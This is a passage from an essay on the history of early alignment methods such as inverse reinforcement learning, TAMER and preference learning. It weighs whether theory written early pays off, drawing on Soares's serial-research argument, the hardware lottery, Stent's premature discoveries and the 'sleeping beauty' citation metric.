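Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks leaving alignment until late is a serious mistake, because some of the work can't be divided among many people. Suppose alignment needs 25 years of research in which each step depends on the one before, and AGI is 26 years away. A project that brings AGI two years closer leaves only 24 years, which is too few even if the project also completes 900 years' worth of work that people could have done in parallel.

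Soares puts much of the study of existing models in the second category, since many researchers can observe them at once. He puts the search for the right concepts in the first. He compares that search to general relativity, which he thinks would have been hard to produce without someone working alone for years, and notes that a field sometimes needs a new generation to replace a bad framework. He expects very little time between the first AGI and disaster, so last-minute interest and money won't help with this kind of work.

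One commenter replied that alignment research cannot get far without capabilities research, just as research on nuclear fusion safety cannot get far without research on how to build a reactor. Aligning an AI requires knowing how it learns and how it extends a concept to new cases, and those are questions about capabilities.

The history of IRL partly supports Soares. Ng and Russell raised the problem of imperfect experts in 2000, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2017 why behaviour alone cannot solve it. It took 17 years to understand the problem this well, and none of the steps in between needed a large computer.

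Whether it had to take 17 years is less clear. Control engineers and economists had already worked on the related problem of ambiguous rewards, so wider reading, which many people can share, might have saved a lot of time.

The cases also give the commenter some support. Much of the early work dealt with uncertain transitions between states, which a language model does not face when writing an answer. Someone preparing for language models in 2004 could not have known to skip this difficulty.

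### Ideas that were left behind

The six methods in the table are a biased sample. They are well known because something important today descends from them or resembles them, so we can't use them to estimate how often early ideas succeed. A fairer sample would also include ideas from the same years that came to nothing. The same papers contain several, including Wilson and colleagues' hidden target policy, the features that Akrour and colleagues' robot built from its sensor readings, APRIL's method for choosing questions and TAMER's allowance for reaction time.

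InstructGPT's training used none of these. Neural networks made the robot's features unnecessary, learning from comparisons of finished answers doesn't require a model of the labellers' reaction time, and a company that can pay for many comparisons has less need to choose each one carefully. Christiano similarly argues that much of earlier alignment research is needed only if learning from human judgments takes an impractical number of them.

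In 2012, the method for choosing questions probably looked like the most impressive part of APRIL and the fitted score like a routine step, but the fitted score is the part that lasted. This is a problem for anyone developing theory now to prepare for future systems, because even good judges of the work might have chosen the wrong part to develop.

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that ideas often succeed because they suit the hardware and software of the day, and that this can make good ideas look like failures. Graphics processors are very well suited to fitting a network to a large set of comparisons, but not to solving a new reinforcement learning problem before every question. The methods for asking fewer questions may therefore have lost out because of the hardware rather than because they were worse ideas.

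### Premature discoveries and sleeping beauties

Historians of science have studied neglected ideas in other fields. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to accepted knowledge. His main example is Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that genes are made of DNA. Geneticists knew about it but could do little with it, because they thought DNA was too monotonous a molecule to carry information. Only one of 20 essays written for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics in 1950 made more than a passing reference to Avery's discovery. New chemical evidence then changed the accepted picture of DNA, and a second experiment supporting Avery's conclusion had an immediate impact in 1952.

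None of the six methods was premature by this test. Each follows in a few steps from the Bellman equation or from standard statistics. Researchers at the time understood the methods well but lacked the means to use them widely. That problem differs from Avery's and is more favorable to the ideas-first view.

Stent also gives an example that led to no discovery. In the 1960s some psychologists reported that they could transfer a memory by injecting one animal with an extract from another. Few neurophysiologists tried to check, and Stent thought this was reasonable, because even if the result were true, they could not have connected it to anything they knew about the brain. Ignoring such claims sometimes delays a real discovery, but it also saves a great deal of time.

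Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured neglect directly, using the citations of 22 million papers. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that attracts little notice for years and then a great deal. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year, and add up how far the paper falls below the line:

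B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ).

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum stops at the year with the most citations. Early citations reduce B heavily. A paper with no citations until its tenth year, when it gets 100, has B = 10 + 20 + … + 90 = 450. With 10 citations in each earlier year, its B would be 40.5.

Ke and colleagues found a continuous range between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. One of the most extreme cases, a statistics paper that Karl Pearson published in 1901, received little attention for more than a century. The top sleeping beauties often became important in a different discipline from the one they were written for.

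The early alignment methods mostly do not fit this pattern, because their fields, though small, stayed active. Researchers published new work on IRL in 2004, 2006, 2007 and 2008, and the groups behind TAMER and PbRL kept developing their methods until deep learning came into use in their fields. Porteus's 1975 result comes closer to the pattern, since machine learning researchers had to establish it again 24 years later.

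*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015), which also covers computer science, cites an earlier finding that when a paper is hardly cited at first, its chance of ever being widely cited falls rapidly as the years pass. Researchers who write theory for systems that are decades away therefore can't count on anyone finding it when those systems arrive. IRL and PbRL had a better chance than most, because some of the people who had worked on them were still in the field when neural networks became good enough to use.
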